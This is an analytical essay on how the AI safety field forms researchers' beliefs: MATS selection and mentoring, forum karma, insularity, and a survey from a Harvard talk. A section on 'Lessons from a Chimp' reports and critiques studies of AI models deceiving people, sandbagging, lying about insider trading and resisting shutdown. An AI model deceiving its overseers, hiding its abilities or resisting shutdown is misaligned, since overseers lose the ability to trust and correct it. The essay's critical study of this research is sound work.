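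The closest result to this is for the 791 empirical applicants who reached stage 3, most of whom had already passed the skills cut. Among them, the risk score's AUC was 0.612. MATS concludes that the signal weakens substantially by this stage and that earlier stages account for most of it. That seems too strong, because 0.612 is not far below 0.646 and the two confidence intervals overlap a lot. Mentors still tended to prefer applicants who were closer to the reference, or who had some other quality that goes with being close to it. Skill still varied among the 791, so ability could explain this preference.

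Some applicants may have given the answers they thought MATS wanted. MATS tells prospective applicants that they should already be familiar with AI risk models and that the strongest applicants show "clear mission alignment". Anyone who took that advice seriously could work out an acceptable ranking of the risks without believing it.

Other applicants may have learned their ranking of risks on a course. If Hanne had absorbed a ranking from *AGI Strategy* and MATS had then favoured her for it, the agreement would look like a result of MATS's selection, though the course had produced it a few months earlier. A fault in the application form makes this harder to check. The form showed the detailed questions about courses to people who had ticked research programmes, and the questions about research programmes to people who had ticked courses, so the records of which course each person took are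 unreliable. MATS could still compare the risk scores of people who ticked "structured course" with those of people who didn't in an afternoon.

Reapplying could have a similar effect. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that streams ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-timers. Perhaps only the stronger candidates reapply. But some may have taken the BlueDot course that rejection letters often recommend, and returned with views closer to those a fellowship expects. MATS does not report whether returning applicants ranked the risks differently from first-timers.

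### Where the analysis comes from

The analysis is unsigned. It very likely came from inside MATS, though the evidence doesn't identify the author. The overview, MATS (2026), is dated May 10 and draws on application records, mentors' ratings and an alumni survey that only MATS would hold. A passage about references credits some of the data labelling to "Sanyu", and MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar* describes a programme manager of that name who runs the application process. The methods notes mention files of the kind people write for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so an AI probably did part of the work.

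It also contains some mistakes. The page on the stages gives 804 people at stage 3, while MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* gives 1,059. Elsewhere the text says that references from government count against an applicant, although the table above it shows the opposite. The fourfold difference between the fifths is too large for this sort of error to explain, and a separate calculation from the same data earlier in May also found it. A difference of two or three points between groups is much less reliable.

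### Who vouches for an applicant

Each applicant could name two referees. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 people who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of everyone else. As a result, about a quarter of the people whom streams ranked had such a referee, compared with a ninth of all applicants. The next largest advantage was for people with a referee who was an academic in AI. Streams ranked 11.3% of them, against 7.1% of those without one. Streams ranked people with a referee from an industry outside AI less often than those without one, at 4.4% against 9.2%.

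From a reference by someone at Redwood Research or METR, a mentor learns that the applicant has done relevant work for a person whose judgment the mentor may know. The applicant has probably also heard how the referee thinks about AI risk, though they may not share the referee's opinions. These references therefore favour people whom the field has already had a chance to influence.

These references may not help to find better fellows. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, in the previous cohort, fellows with such a referee got slightly higher ratings from their mentors. But once MATS took its central reviewers' scores into account, knowing about the referee did not help predict those ratings. That calculation covered only 59 fellows, and the reviewers had already scored applicants on "AI safety motivation", so their scores may already have reflected the same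 information.

### From committed newcomers to skilled engineers

In 2023 MATS required fellows to have background knowledge at the level of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course built on Ngo's curriculum, and described this as a barrier to entry. It advertised mainly by word of mouth, on AI safety channels and job boards, and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Critics had complained that programmes like MATS would train people who went on to make AI more powerful, and MATS wanted applicants motivated to reduce catastrophic risk. This was a good reason for the requirement, but it also meant that fellows arrived with one syllabus in common.

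Since then MATS has put more weight on technical skill, and some people in the field think it has gone too far. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote in the comments on his *AI safety undervalues founders* that the programme's bar had risen with every cohort, with the acceptance rate falling from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that half of recent fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all" (a threat to humanity's survival). Kidd disagreed, and said a growing number of mentors mainly want people who can carry out experiments.

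Lermen, who was a fellow in both the fourth and eighth cohorts, compared them in *Simon Lermen's Shortform*. Lermen called Habryka's remark "sadly somewhat true" of the eighth cohort, some of whose members seemed never to have thought about the subject, but believed that most were very worried about it. Fellows had to take an online course in the fundamentals before the fourth cohort began, but not before the eighth.

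If Habryka is even partly right, this selection effect has weakened, because people who have hardly thought about existential risk can't have been chosen for sharing a view of it. Another commenter on Kidd's post suggested this happened because people who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the early cohorts, leaving fewer for the later ones. If so, prior agreement should be strongest among the earliest fellows, who have had the most time to become senior. The 2026 scores show that some of the effect remains, and it could grow again. An internal MATS memo argues for stricter filtering on commitment to AI safety, and the analysis recommends keeping the question about ranking risks. But MATS describes the application for its January 2027 cohort as two long answers, a reasoning test, the names of two referees and some track-specific questions, with no mention of ranking risks.

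### Selection after admission

Selection continues after fellows arrive. In earlier cohorts, according to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rated fellows on skill in their research area, how well they carried out research, knowledge of AI safety, and "mission alignment". MATS found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in these ratings, and calls this a halo effect. A mentor who thinks a fellow is brilliant will probably also rate that fellow as committed to the mission, and perhaps vice versa. So a fellow who argued against the mentor's whole approach could get a lower rating for research skill without the mentor intending it.

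Fellows are selected again when they ask for an extension. According to MATS (2026), the decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. The review gives some protection to a fellow who has fallen out with a mentor over ideas. About 75% of fellows continue, so this step removes far fewer people than admission does, and some of those who leave will have taken a job.

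## What fellows take from their mentors

MATS fellows sign up to somebody else's research agenda before their fellowship begins. MATS groups its streams, each led by one or more mentors, into broad areas called tracks, such as empirical research or biosecurity. It compares choosing a stream to applying to PhD supervisors. The comparison is fair, except that a PhD student has years to move away from the supervisor's interests, while a fellow in the autumn 2026 round had ten weeks.

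### How the first weeks settle the question

A stream's mentors usually set its threat model. One stream that MATS advertised for autumn 2026 was about secret loyalties, meaning language models that covertly work for a particular person or group. Its mentors already regarded these as a "pressing threat". Another was about scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it, and its mentors wanted to know how future models might come to do this. A fellow who doubted either threat model would still spend the autumn working on it.

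Mentors give fellows very different amounts of choice about their projects. In MATS's published descriptions, the mentors of a cybersecurity benchmarks stream said they would assign the direction and leave the tactics to fellows. A biosecurity mentor offered "wide latitude", even for ideas the mentor had never considered, as long as both agreed the project was useful and feasible. In a stream on monitoring AI agents, everyone worked on parts of one project. That mentor advised fellows against side projects, but hoped they would understand the project better than the mentor did within a few weeks. Among the winter 2023–24 fellows, the most common arrangement was in between, with the mentor shaping the project and the fellow having some say in it.

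The Anthropic stream had the clearest timetable. Mentors pitched projects at the start, and fellows could pitch their own. Fellows had about a week to try projects before submitting their preferences. From the second week, each fellow had a project, and the mentor who had pitched it made the main decisions at its milestones. If Hanne joined this stream, she would have about a week to judge which research ideas were promising, one of the skills she came to learn.

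Fellows' methods tend to follow from their projects. MATS defines its Empirical track by method, with fellows training, probing and measuring real models rather than relying only on reasoning from first principles. This is a good way to find out that you are wrong about a model, but it helps less with a question like Luis's about bargaining power, which no experiment on a language model will settle.

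Fellows do have to defend their choice of project in writing. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 programme, each fellow submitted a research plan, which MATS alumni marked out of 100. The threat model was worth 20 points, the theory of change 40 and the planned work 40, and the median score was 76. Few PhD students have to write a plan like this. But a fellow who has already spent a month on a project has a strong incentive to find a threat model that suits it. Many fellows also reused parts of their plans in grant applications, and MATS considered the marks when it decided who could stay on, so few fellows would write in the plan that their project was probably pointless.

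### "Download but don't defer"

MATS has known about this problem since at least 2023, when Ryan Kidd listed criticisms of MATS and similar programmes. One was that fellows might defer to their mentors and leave important assumptions unexamined, which would lower the quality of thinking across the field.

Kidd replied that MATS encouraged fellows to own their projects and told them to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how the mentor sees the problem without accepting that view on trust. Fellows spent far more time with one another than with mentors, and several had switched mentors when their interests diverged. Fellows had to write the research plan a month into the in-person phase. MATS deliberately included mentors with different agendas, and its seminar speakers disagreed with each other. Fellows from one stream usually shared an office, so MATS split them up for housing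 and for discussion groups on the Alignment 201 course. It also gave fellows support staff who took no part in evaluating them, so fellows could raise problems they would not take to a mentor.

MATS has struggled to interest fellows in discussion groups. For winter 2023–24 it replaced Alignment 201 with seven weekly discussions of questions such as how hard alignment is. The median fellow attended four, and more than half of fellows wanted fewer. One complained that it got much harder to spare half a day as deadlines approached. MATS decided to make the next series opt-in. Kidd later wrote that MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, and that they generally drew little engagement compared with the seminars. A commenter suspected that fellows were too busy competing for extension funding, but Kidd doubted this because 75% of the latest cohort had received extensions.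 The fellows most absorbed in a mentor's project are probably the least likely to take an afternoon away from it to discuss whether it makes sense.

One reader of Kidd's 2023 reply objected that it treated two opposite problems, too many naive views and too much deference, as one. The reader argued that newcomers often stay naive because they learn from each other rather than from experienced people, so more deference is part of the solution. The reader wanted mentors who were willing to teach and did not think of deference as bad.

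MATS answered that it was trying to avoid both a field full of overconfident beginners who repeat basic mistakes because nobody learned the experts' models, and a field stuck in its existing ideas because everybody learned those models and stopped there. So MATS selects people who can absorb a mentor's thinking, then encourages them to question it and debate it with peers. But the reader had blamed naivety on time with peers, which is Kidd's remedy for deference. Time with peers works best when they have learned different things. A fellow who has spent a month on interpretability and a fellow from a governance stream can tell each other things they wouldn't hear from their own mentors, while two fellows from the same stream will mostly repeat what both have already heard.

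### The open letter

In *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), Roman Leventov argued that MATS relied too much on mentors to teach judgment. Leventov thought independent alignment researchers need to be exceptionally good at the philosophy of science, because the field has no settled theory and its subject overlaps with ethics. University students pick this up from their supervisors by "osmosis", which Leventov considered a poor method even over several years, since it depends on how good the supervisor is, and a worse one over a few months. The previous cohort's seminars had hardly touched on the philosophy of science, apart from a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing, and Leventov asked for many more seminars on it.

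One commenter called the letter "just wrong" in several ways. The commenter said that engineering teaches people to think concretely and that quick experiments make it harder to stay wrong. MATS also aims to place people at organisations such as Redwood Research and Anthropic, so it shouldn't be judged as a school for independent thinkers. Leventov conceded that someone who joins a team with a clear agenda needs philosophy less. This division of labour is sensible as long as the people who set the agenda are right, but if they are wrong, nobody else on the team has been trained to notice.

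A director of MATS replied that the programme had already run several workshops on research strategy and planned others on originality. Leventov welcomed this and said most of it had not been visible from outside. But Leventov wanted limits on originality. Adam Shimi, who ran the Refine incubator, had called for far more conceptual approaches to alignment, while Leventov thought five to seven were probably enough.

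They also discussed the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Andy Clark as possible speakers. The director thought both could give interesting seminars but worried about encouraging fellows to see AI as humanlike, and preferred to picture it as an "alien god". Leventov replied that a sound philosophy of human thought and values would help people trying to align AI with those values. A programme director's picture of AI can affect which speakers fellows hear, including fellows whose mentors see AI quite differently.

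### Which agendas are on offer

Having different mentors keeps fellows' views diverse only if the mentors' agendas differ. In winter 2023–24, 52% of the fellows' final talks featured interpretability. Ten of the 63 fellows had also done the same month of remote training with one mentor, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Nanda's trainees read the same few papers and discussed whether this kind of interpretability was useful, though they were competing for places to work on it.

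MATS decided that interpretability took up too much of the programme. It planned to reduce that share and add governance mentors and more work on evaluations, control and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check themselves). It also recognised that a programme with about 60 fellows, in a field it estimated at about 500 technical researchers, could unintentionally steer the whole field. A commenter who had made similar criticisms during that cohort later wrote that the field would have been meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into interpretability on the word of a few senior people.

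The range is wider now. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 56 streams for winter 2027 across seven tracks, including biosecurity, systems security and founding new organisations. The Empirical track has 34 of them, some shared with other tracks, and MATS names interpretability as one of seven kinds of work in that track. The Theory track has only six streams. Kidd has described a growing shift from theoretical to empirical mentors. One commenter counted six mentors working on the basic theory of agency in an early cohort and two in a recent one, although the total number of mentors had grown.

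Some mentors also reach new researchers before the fellowship. SERI MATS, as the programme was then called, listed Nate Soares, Beth Barnes, Victoria Krakovna and Richard Ngo as mentors for winter 2022, and all four had written required readings for Ngo's course. Krakovna and Ngo have streams again for winter 2027, as do Dewi Erwan of BlueDot and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong. A new researcher could read what Krakovna wrote about the robot arm, agree with it, and then spend three months working for her.

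MATS chooses mentors partly by asking what trusted experts think of them and their agendas. It also asks whether an agenda could lead to a new way of thinking about the problem, which favours variety. Kidd put the mentor acceptance rate at 100% for summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026. As this rate falls, the range of views among fellows depends more on a small group of people most fellows never meet.

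### What employers reward

Fellows who want jobs have good reason to work on an existing agenda. For a study of talent needs published by MATS in 2026, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Teichman found that technical organisations mostly wanted "Iterators", who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda. The study also suggests that training people who set new agendas may do the field more good. Most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more routine experimental work. These are impressions from interviews, and Teichman did not check how well the previous study, from 2024, had predicted demand.

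According to the study, a mentor's good opinion matters so much because senior researchers have little time to supervise, so organisations look for people they have worked with or whom a trusted colleague recommends. A fellow who spends ten weeks arguing that the mentor's agenda is mistaken therefore risks a poor reference as well as a poor rating. The interviewees also complained that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation that included independence, which might help if mentors can recognise independence in a fellow who disagrees with them.

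Projects with visible results also help a career more than thinking does. One MATS mentor, who had once spent most of a three-month internship thinking about AI safety, found most of the projects at a recent poster session shallow. For the next cohort, this mentor chose fellows who would be happy just to think. An applicant with no technical background replied that mentors like that had been very hard to find.

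### Nanda on inside views

People entering AI safety often hear that they should form an inside view, which in this community means a view built from their own understanding of the arguments. Nanda found this advice so stressful that he almost gave up on the field. He thought he had to work out for himself, before graduating, whether AI safety mattered and which research direction was best. He eventually did three internships, joined Anthropic to work on interpretability, and found that his views developed over time.

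Nanda is unconvinced that accuracy is a good reason to form inside views, because it isn't hard to find people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, and the average view of several such people will probably be more accurate than a beginner's own conclusion. In *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, the slides for a talk, he calls accuracy an overrated reason and says that nobody can avoid deferring altogether. He cares more about motivation, because it is hard to work on something you don't believe in, and about research skill, because a researcher makes many small decisions that depend on knowing why the work matters. He thinks a mentor's main purpose is to give fellows a way of making those decisions until they have their own.

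Nanda also gave a reason to form inside views that concerns the community. Suppose he works on a problem because Alice thinks it matters. Bob, who doubts Alice, sees two people who believe in it and joins them, and then Charlie sees three. This is an information cascade, in which everyone's belief depends on Alice's. Nanda therefore tries to separate what he believes from his own reasoning from what he believes after taking other people's opinions into account. He considered this a legitimate reason to form inside views, but not one worth more than 5% of his effort. It may matter more to a funder, because ten people asked only for their overall beliefs could all be repeating Alice's opinion.

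Nanda argues for adopting a mentor's view with a toy example in which ten good researchers all believe different things and a newcomer can't tell who is right. The newcomer should give each a 10% chance of being right, but will get much more done by picking one at random and adopting that person's views completely. This is good advice for one newcomer, but whether it is good for a whole cohort depends on each fellow choosing at random. If exactly one of the ten is right and 60 fellows choose independently at random, an average of six will join the right researcher, and the chance that nobody does is about 0.2%. If all 60 follow the same randomly chosen researcher, the average is still six, but the chance that nobody works on the right agenda is 90%. The winter 2023–24 talks show that fellows don't choose at random.

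Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Nanda had understated the value of inside views. Shah's example is a newcomer, Bob, who asks an expert what to work on and hears "robustness". That answer leaves out nearly everything the expert knows about why robustness would help, so Bob will probably work on the wrong kind of robustness. Shah thought Bob should use the expert to decide what to think about, and then work out the reasons himself. He said Bob could also carry out the expert's agenda if the expert mentored him. A fellowship provides more or less that arrangement. Nanda broadly agreed, and said he had been writing partly for people in less technical roles.

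For practice, Nanda recommends explaining a researcher's view back to them until they agree with the summary, and breaking a large claim into smaller ones. His slides take the claim that it's worth reducing the risk from AGI and break it into four parts: AGI will probably arrive within 50 years, it will by default want to cause a catastrophe, it will probably succeed, and people can do something now to make this less likely. He encourages people to attack each part, for instance by arguing that alignment will be easy. But Luis could do the exercise perfectly without reaching his question about ownership, because all four parts concern an AI with bad aims. Shah pointed out that finding the right parts is a major difficulty, and that he and another safety researcher would divide the case for AI safety differently.

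### When the views do not come

A data scientist in Finland with several years' experience of machine learning tried hard to form a view on AI risk and failed. She read the two standard books and took Ngo's course. In discussions she found herself acting as a version of herself that was "AI safety compatible", with the right slang and more relaxed assumptions about future systems. When a meeting ended, she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. New arguments changed what this version of her thought but barely changed her own intuitions. She was also afraid of finding that AI risk was not a priority, because then a movement she loved had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave it.

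She is only one case, and she wasn't a fellow. But a fellow has more to lose than she did, and mentors and other fellows would have trouble telling this sort of performance from agreement. She had learned the vocabulary without reaching any conclusion of her own, so her performance fits neither the shared-judgment nor the shared-vocabulary reading.

Although she considered herself a failure at forming views, her effort did lead to one improvement in the course. She had complained that it described an AI as "deceiving" people when, in her view, the people had judged its behaviour badly. Ngo agreed that the wording was ambiguous and replaced it with a more careful claim. This is the benefit to the community that Nanda had in mind.

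### What alumni surveys can show

MATS's 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 respondents, is useful on careers. Respondents credited skills, résumés and connections, and 21 credited a reference from their mentor, which fits what employers told Teichman. The analysts concluded that alumni name connections and credentials more often than skills, although skills ranked first in their table.

The winter 2023–24 fellows rated themselves out of ten at the start and end of the programme, which comes closer to measuring what they learned. Their largest average gain, 1.93 points, was in understanding the agendas of the major alignment organisations. A ten meant a fellow could talk to a researcher at any of these organisations and sound fluent in that organisation's thinking. The average gain for theory of change was 1.25. If the ratings are accurate, fellows learned the vocabulary of several organisations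 and not just their mentor's, as the shared-vocabulary reading predicts. But a fellow could report these gains whether they had adopted all of their mentor's opinions or rejected them.

MATS could easily find out more. It asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank a set of AI risks, so it could ask fellows to rank them again in the last week of the programme and ask mentors to rank them too. If fellows' rankings were already closer to their own mentor's than to other mentors' when they applied, that would be a selection effect. If their rankings moved more towards their own mentor's than towards other mentors' during the programme, the mentor probably contributed to the change. MATS could then ask fellows again a year or two later, when fewer of them would need a reference from their mentor.

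## How online forums spread and filter views

Hanne's course lasts a few weeks and a fellowship a few months, but she may read the same three forums for years before and after them. *LessWrong FAQ* describes LessWrong as a community for people who want to reason and make decisions better. It has become the main meeting place for many alignment researchers. The EA Forum is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, so it has posts on global health and animal welfare as well as AI. The Alignment Forum is narrower and mostly technical.

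The same team runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and the two sites share a database. According to *Welcome and FAQ*, every new Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, and Alignment Forum members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum. A funder who hears that an argument was well received on both sites may therefore be hearing about the same discussion twice.

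### Who can post on the Alignment Forum

An older guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, counted about 50 to 100 members who could post and comment directly on the Alignment Forum. They were researchers at organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their collaborators. Everyone else starts on LessWrong and can submit posts to the Alignment Forum. Moderators decide within three days whether to accept a submission, according to *AF Non Member Submission Success*.

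Membership of the Alignment Forum is hard to get. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher complained of being refused after a long and opaque process. The researcher had co-written a post summarising 70 papers on interpretable machine learning but couldn't answer comments on it there. A moderator replied that the team basically never invites anyone it doesn't trust a lot, or anyone without a long record of alignment work it thinks is good. The moderator added that membership is much more powerful than permission to post, since members can promote other people's work.

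According to a comment on the older guide, the strictness is meant to let researchers trust that everything on the forum will interest them, even if it misses some good posts. The posts it misses are probably more often those that start from an unfamiliar question, because moderators and members will find it easier to recognise good work on an agenda they know. If Luis wrote an essay on AI and bargaining power, anyone could read it on LessWrong immediately, but the researchers he most wanted to reach might never see it.

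### How votes order posts

Readers of all three sites vote posts and comments up or down. The total is called karma, and posts with more karma stay on the front page longer, where they can collect still more. Users also accumulate karma from what they write, which makes their own votes count for more. According to *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote on LessWrong is worth one point from a user with no karma and two from a user with 1,000. The range is wider for strong votes, which readers cast by holding the button down. A participant in the EA Forum debate *Vote power should scale with karma* said a strong upvote was worth two points from a new user and eight from a user with high karma.

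*Revisiting the karma system* argues that giving users with high karma heavier votes multiplies groupthink. The most active users are likely to be the most committed to the movement and its usual beliefs, so those beliefs would get extra attention even if all votes were equal. A defender of weighted votes replied in the EA Forum debate that people with high karma mostly have good taste in posts. The defender rarely saw strong downvotes bury good comments, and strongly upvoted such comments when it happened. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't account for comments that people chose not to write because they expected a bad reception.

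LessWrong and the EA Forum let readers vote on whether they agree with a comment separately from giving it karma. A reader can therefore reward a careful argument while marking its conclusion as wrong. People who shared a vocabulary but not a set of judgments would vote this way. But readers can still give more karma to comments they agree with.

### What one early vote can do

The best causal evidence on votes comes from a randomised experiment on a different kind of site, a social news site, which Muchnik, Aral and Taylor report in *Social influence bias* (2013). They gave some comments an initial upvote and others an initial downvote. Because the votes were assigned at random, any later difference had to come from the added vote and not from the quality of the comment.

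In the *Science* paper on social influence bias (Taylor, 2013), the added upvote raised comments' final scores by 25%. The downvote had no lasting effect on average, because some readers also downvoted the comment while others upvoted it to compensate. The researchers also followed the same users over time to see whether the added votes had attracted more generous voters. They found little sign of this and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing how they rated.

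Some readers upvote buried comments to correct their scores. Fewer seem to correct the scores of overpraised comments, but some do. In a discussion of *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), a LessWrong user described voting to bring a comment to the score they thought it deserved, even strongly downvoting one that stood at 18 when they thought it should have had 10. If enough people vote like this, herding should fade. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* examines more generally whether a worse option that gets an early lead will keep it. On a forum, correction depends on people still seeing the better post, and they may not if it has already dropped off the front page.

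If the 25% increase carried over exactly, one early upvote would raise a post's final score from 40 points to 50. The true figure for AI safety forums could be quite different. Herding on the news site varied by topic and by whether a comment came from a reader's friend or enemy. Weighted votes might strengthen herding, and readers who know about this bias might resist it. The experiment also measured ratings, and someone can upvote a post without believing it. Still, the experiment gives funders good reason not to treat a score of 100 as the sum of many separate judgments.

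### The four sites that Ahmed studied

Votes are only one way a community passes on its views. "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (*First Monday*, 2024), examines the wider system. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune was paying for a rapid expansion of the field. The team wanted to know how a tight-knit group reproduced its ideas, and how those ideas then reached the media and governments.

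In this qualitative study, the team examined the community's practices at what an announcement by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, lists as four core sites: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Each could pass on a view. A career adviser tells Hanne which problems are worth working on. On a forecasting site, she is asked when AGI will arrive, and she gets used to thinking of that as the main question. Safety research gives her papers to cite, and a prize can pay an outsider to work on a problem that the community chose.

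Ahmed and colleagues argue that these practices reinforce one another and sustain a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Their study is evidence that the channels exist, but it doesn't measure what individuals believed before and after using them. It therefore can't show whether the channels changed people's views or attracted people who already held them.

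Ahmed told Hendrix about repeatedly meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Ahmed also said that some computer science professors used money from Bankman-Fried's fund to get out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. A count of believers based on membership or grants would have included all of these people. But the professors may have spent that semester on the funder's questions, which could affect a field even if nobody's opinions changed.

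A LessWrong reader objected that the paper's introduction lists much of what the team did without making the main finding clear, which is a criticism of the writing more than the evidence. A more serious weakness is that contributors to the special issue reviewed each other's papers. The editors explained that critical work on power in AI had been hard to publish elsewhere, and that they wanted a supportive process. Reviewers who share an outlook can miss the same mistakes, and critics raise the same concern about AI safety forums.

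### Insularity and speed

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Ford argues that AI safety researchers escaped the slowness of universities by building a separate community, but lost outside scrutiny in the process. They train in the same programmes, publish on their own sites and depend on a small circle of funders with ties to effective altruism. Many of them also live with, date and work beside each other in a few cities. The largest of those funders, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as Ford discloses.

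Several researchers told Ford how the separation works in practice. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Alex Altair, who had been choosing people for a new research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

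Krueger had earlier asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because researchers who believe it won't look for outside readers who could find their mistakes.

Ford's main example of the downside is interpretability, the subject of half the final talks in one MATS cohort. Dan Hendrycks blamed its popularity on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), an older field, complained that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing NLP methods.

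In the article, Ford grants that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have detailed, good-faith discussions at a speed that journals rarely manage. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center pointed out that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to spend on writing. In conventional peer review, overworked reviewers also increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT.

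A forum should be compared with peer review as it actually works, and the forum will often do better. A commenter can find an error within hours that a tired referee would never find. But commenters are less likely to notice an assumption that they all learned from the same course. *An Alignment Journal*, an announcement of a journal for the field, describes the field's peer review as fragmented and says that reviewers have too little reason to review. A journal could help if it recruited some reviewers who don't already read the forums.

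*aog's Shortform* argues that an insular, close-knit "scene" also makes new ideas more likely, because its members can develop thoughts that would seem strange to outsiders. aog sees more than one scene in AI risk. The cluster around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and LessWrong thinks disaster is likely and wants to pause or stop AI development, while the one around Redwood, METR and Anthropic works on practical safety techniques. These groups can at least correct each other's views on a pause.

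### Chimpanzees and scheming models

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) apply the worry about groupthink to research on scheming, which they compare with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar success with another chimpanzee, Nim, and documented every session. When he studied the recordings, he found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting Nim's signs. The field lost its funding soon after he published.

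The deception experiment that persuaded Adaeze could have the same flaw. Summerfield and colleagues think this is a real risk because researchers who worry about AI may read too much into its bad behaviour. They add that a small, overlapping set of authors from one tight-knit community wrote most of the papers, so there is "an ever-present risk of researcher bias and 'groupthink'".

Their detailed criticisms are more useful than the general warning. They object to anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and language that attributes too much to the models. One widely repeated anecdote is that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and lied to get help with a test meant to keep bots out. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a well-known experiment on sandbagging, which means a model hiding its abilities, the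 researchers had instructed or trained the model to give wrong answers, so the result might only show that models do as they are told.

They also suggest a control for experiments in which a model resists being shut down. A researcher could tell a model to recommend dessert A while telling it that dessert B is better. If the model wavers between desserts about as much as it wavers over shutting down, its resistance to shutdown may come from contradictory instructions and have little to do with self-preservation.

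The paper seems to have no full published reply, but some of the researchers it criticises had already partly answered it. Those who reported a model lying about insider trading called their result an existence proof and said they drew no conclusion about how often it would happen. That defence works if the question is whether a model can do such a thing. Someone ranking threat models also needs to know how likely it is, and the caveat tends to get lost as the story spreads. The evidence has also improved since July 2025, because a real breakout like that of OpenAI's agents, whatever its cause, is more informative than a role-play.

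The charge of groupthink is itself rather anecdotal. Summerfield and colleagues don't count how often the same authors appear, or show that the papers they criticize have more faults than others in machine learning. They credit the field with high standards for sharing data and code, and with a growing use of control conditions. They also work at the UK AI Security Institute, an employer in the field they are criticizing.

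### Proposed rules for evidence

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles to make such mistakes easier to catch. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish null results, keep a record of what they don't know, and have an independent team try to refute major safety claims. Exploratory work would have lighter requirements, such as labelling conjecture clearly. Navaie admits that a laboratory that adopted the code alone would take on the extra work while its competitors moved faster, and suggests that journals, funders and regulators require it. Navaie also suggests that funders might spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims.

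In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie concludes that such checks can't be common, since even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 27.8%. But he coded all ten papers himself, and a paper usually comes out before anyone else has had a chance to replicate it, so it can't cite the replication. Searching for later papers that repeated each experiment would be a better measure.

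Navaie presents the code partly as a remedy for the insularity that Ahmed and colleagues described, because outsiders could check a claim without trusting its author. This would help Adaeze more than Luis. Navaie first states the eighth principle as a call for devil's advocates and audits by people from other disciplines, who might well ask who will own the systems. In the scoring guide, however, it becomes "decision relevance", and a paper can get full marks for it even if no one has looked for a missing question.

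## Whether a short course or talk changes beliefs

Hardly anyone has measured whether learning about AI safety changes what people believe. The most detailed before-and-after figures come from a public evening event at Harvard on March 11, 2026, which about 180 people attended. It was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on which Lens Academy bases its introduction. Nate Soares, one of the book's authors, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then took questions for 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin had collected objections beforehand, such as the argument that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values.

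### One hour at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience by phone browser before and after the event, using the same questions, and matched the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

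Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and six gave a lower one. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change sound bigger than it was. How much people's answers changed depended heavily on how much they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Had heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
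|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
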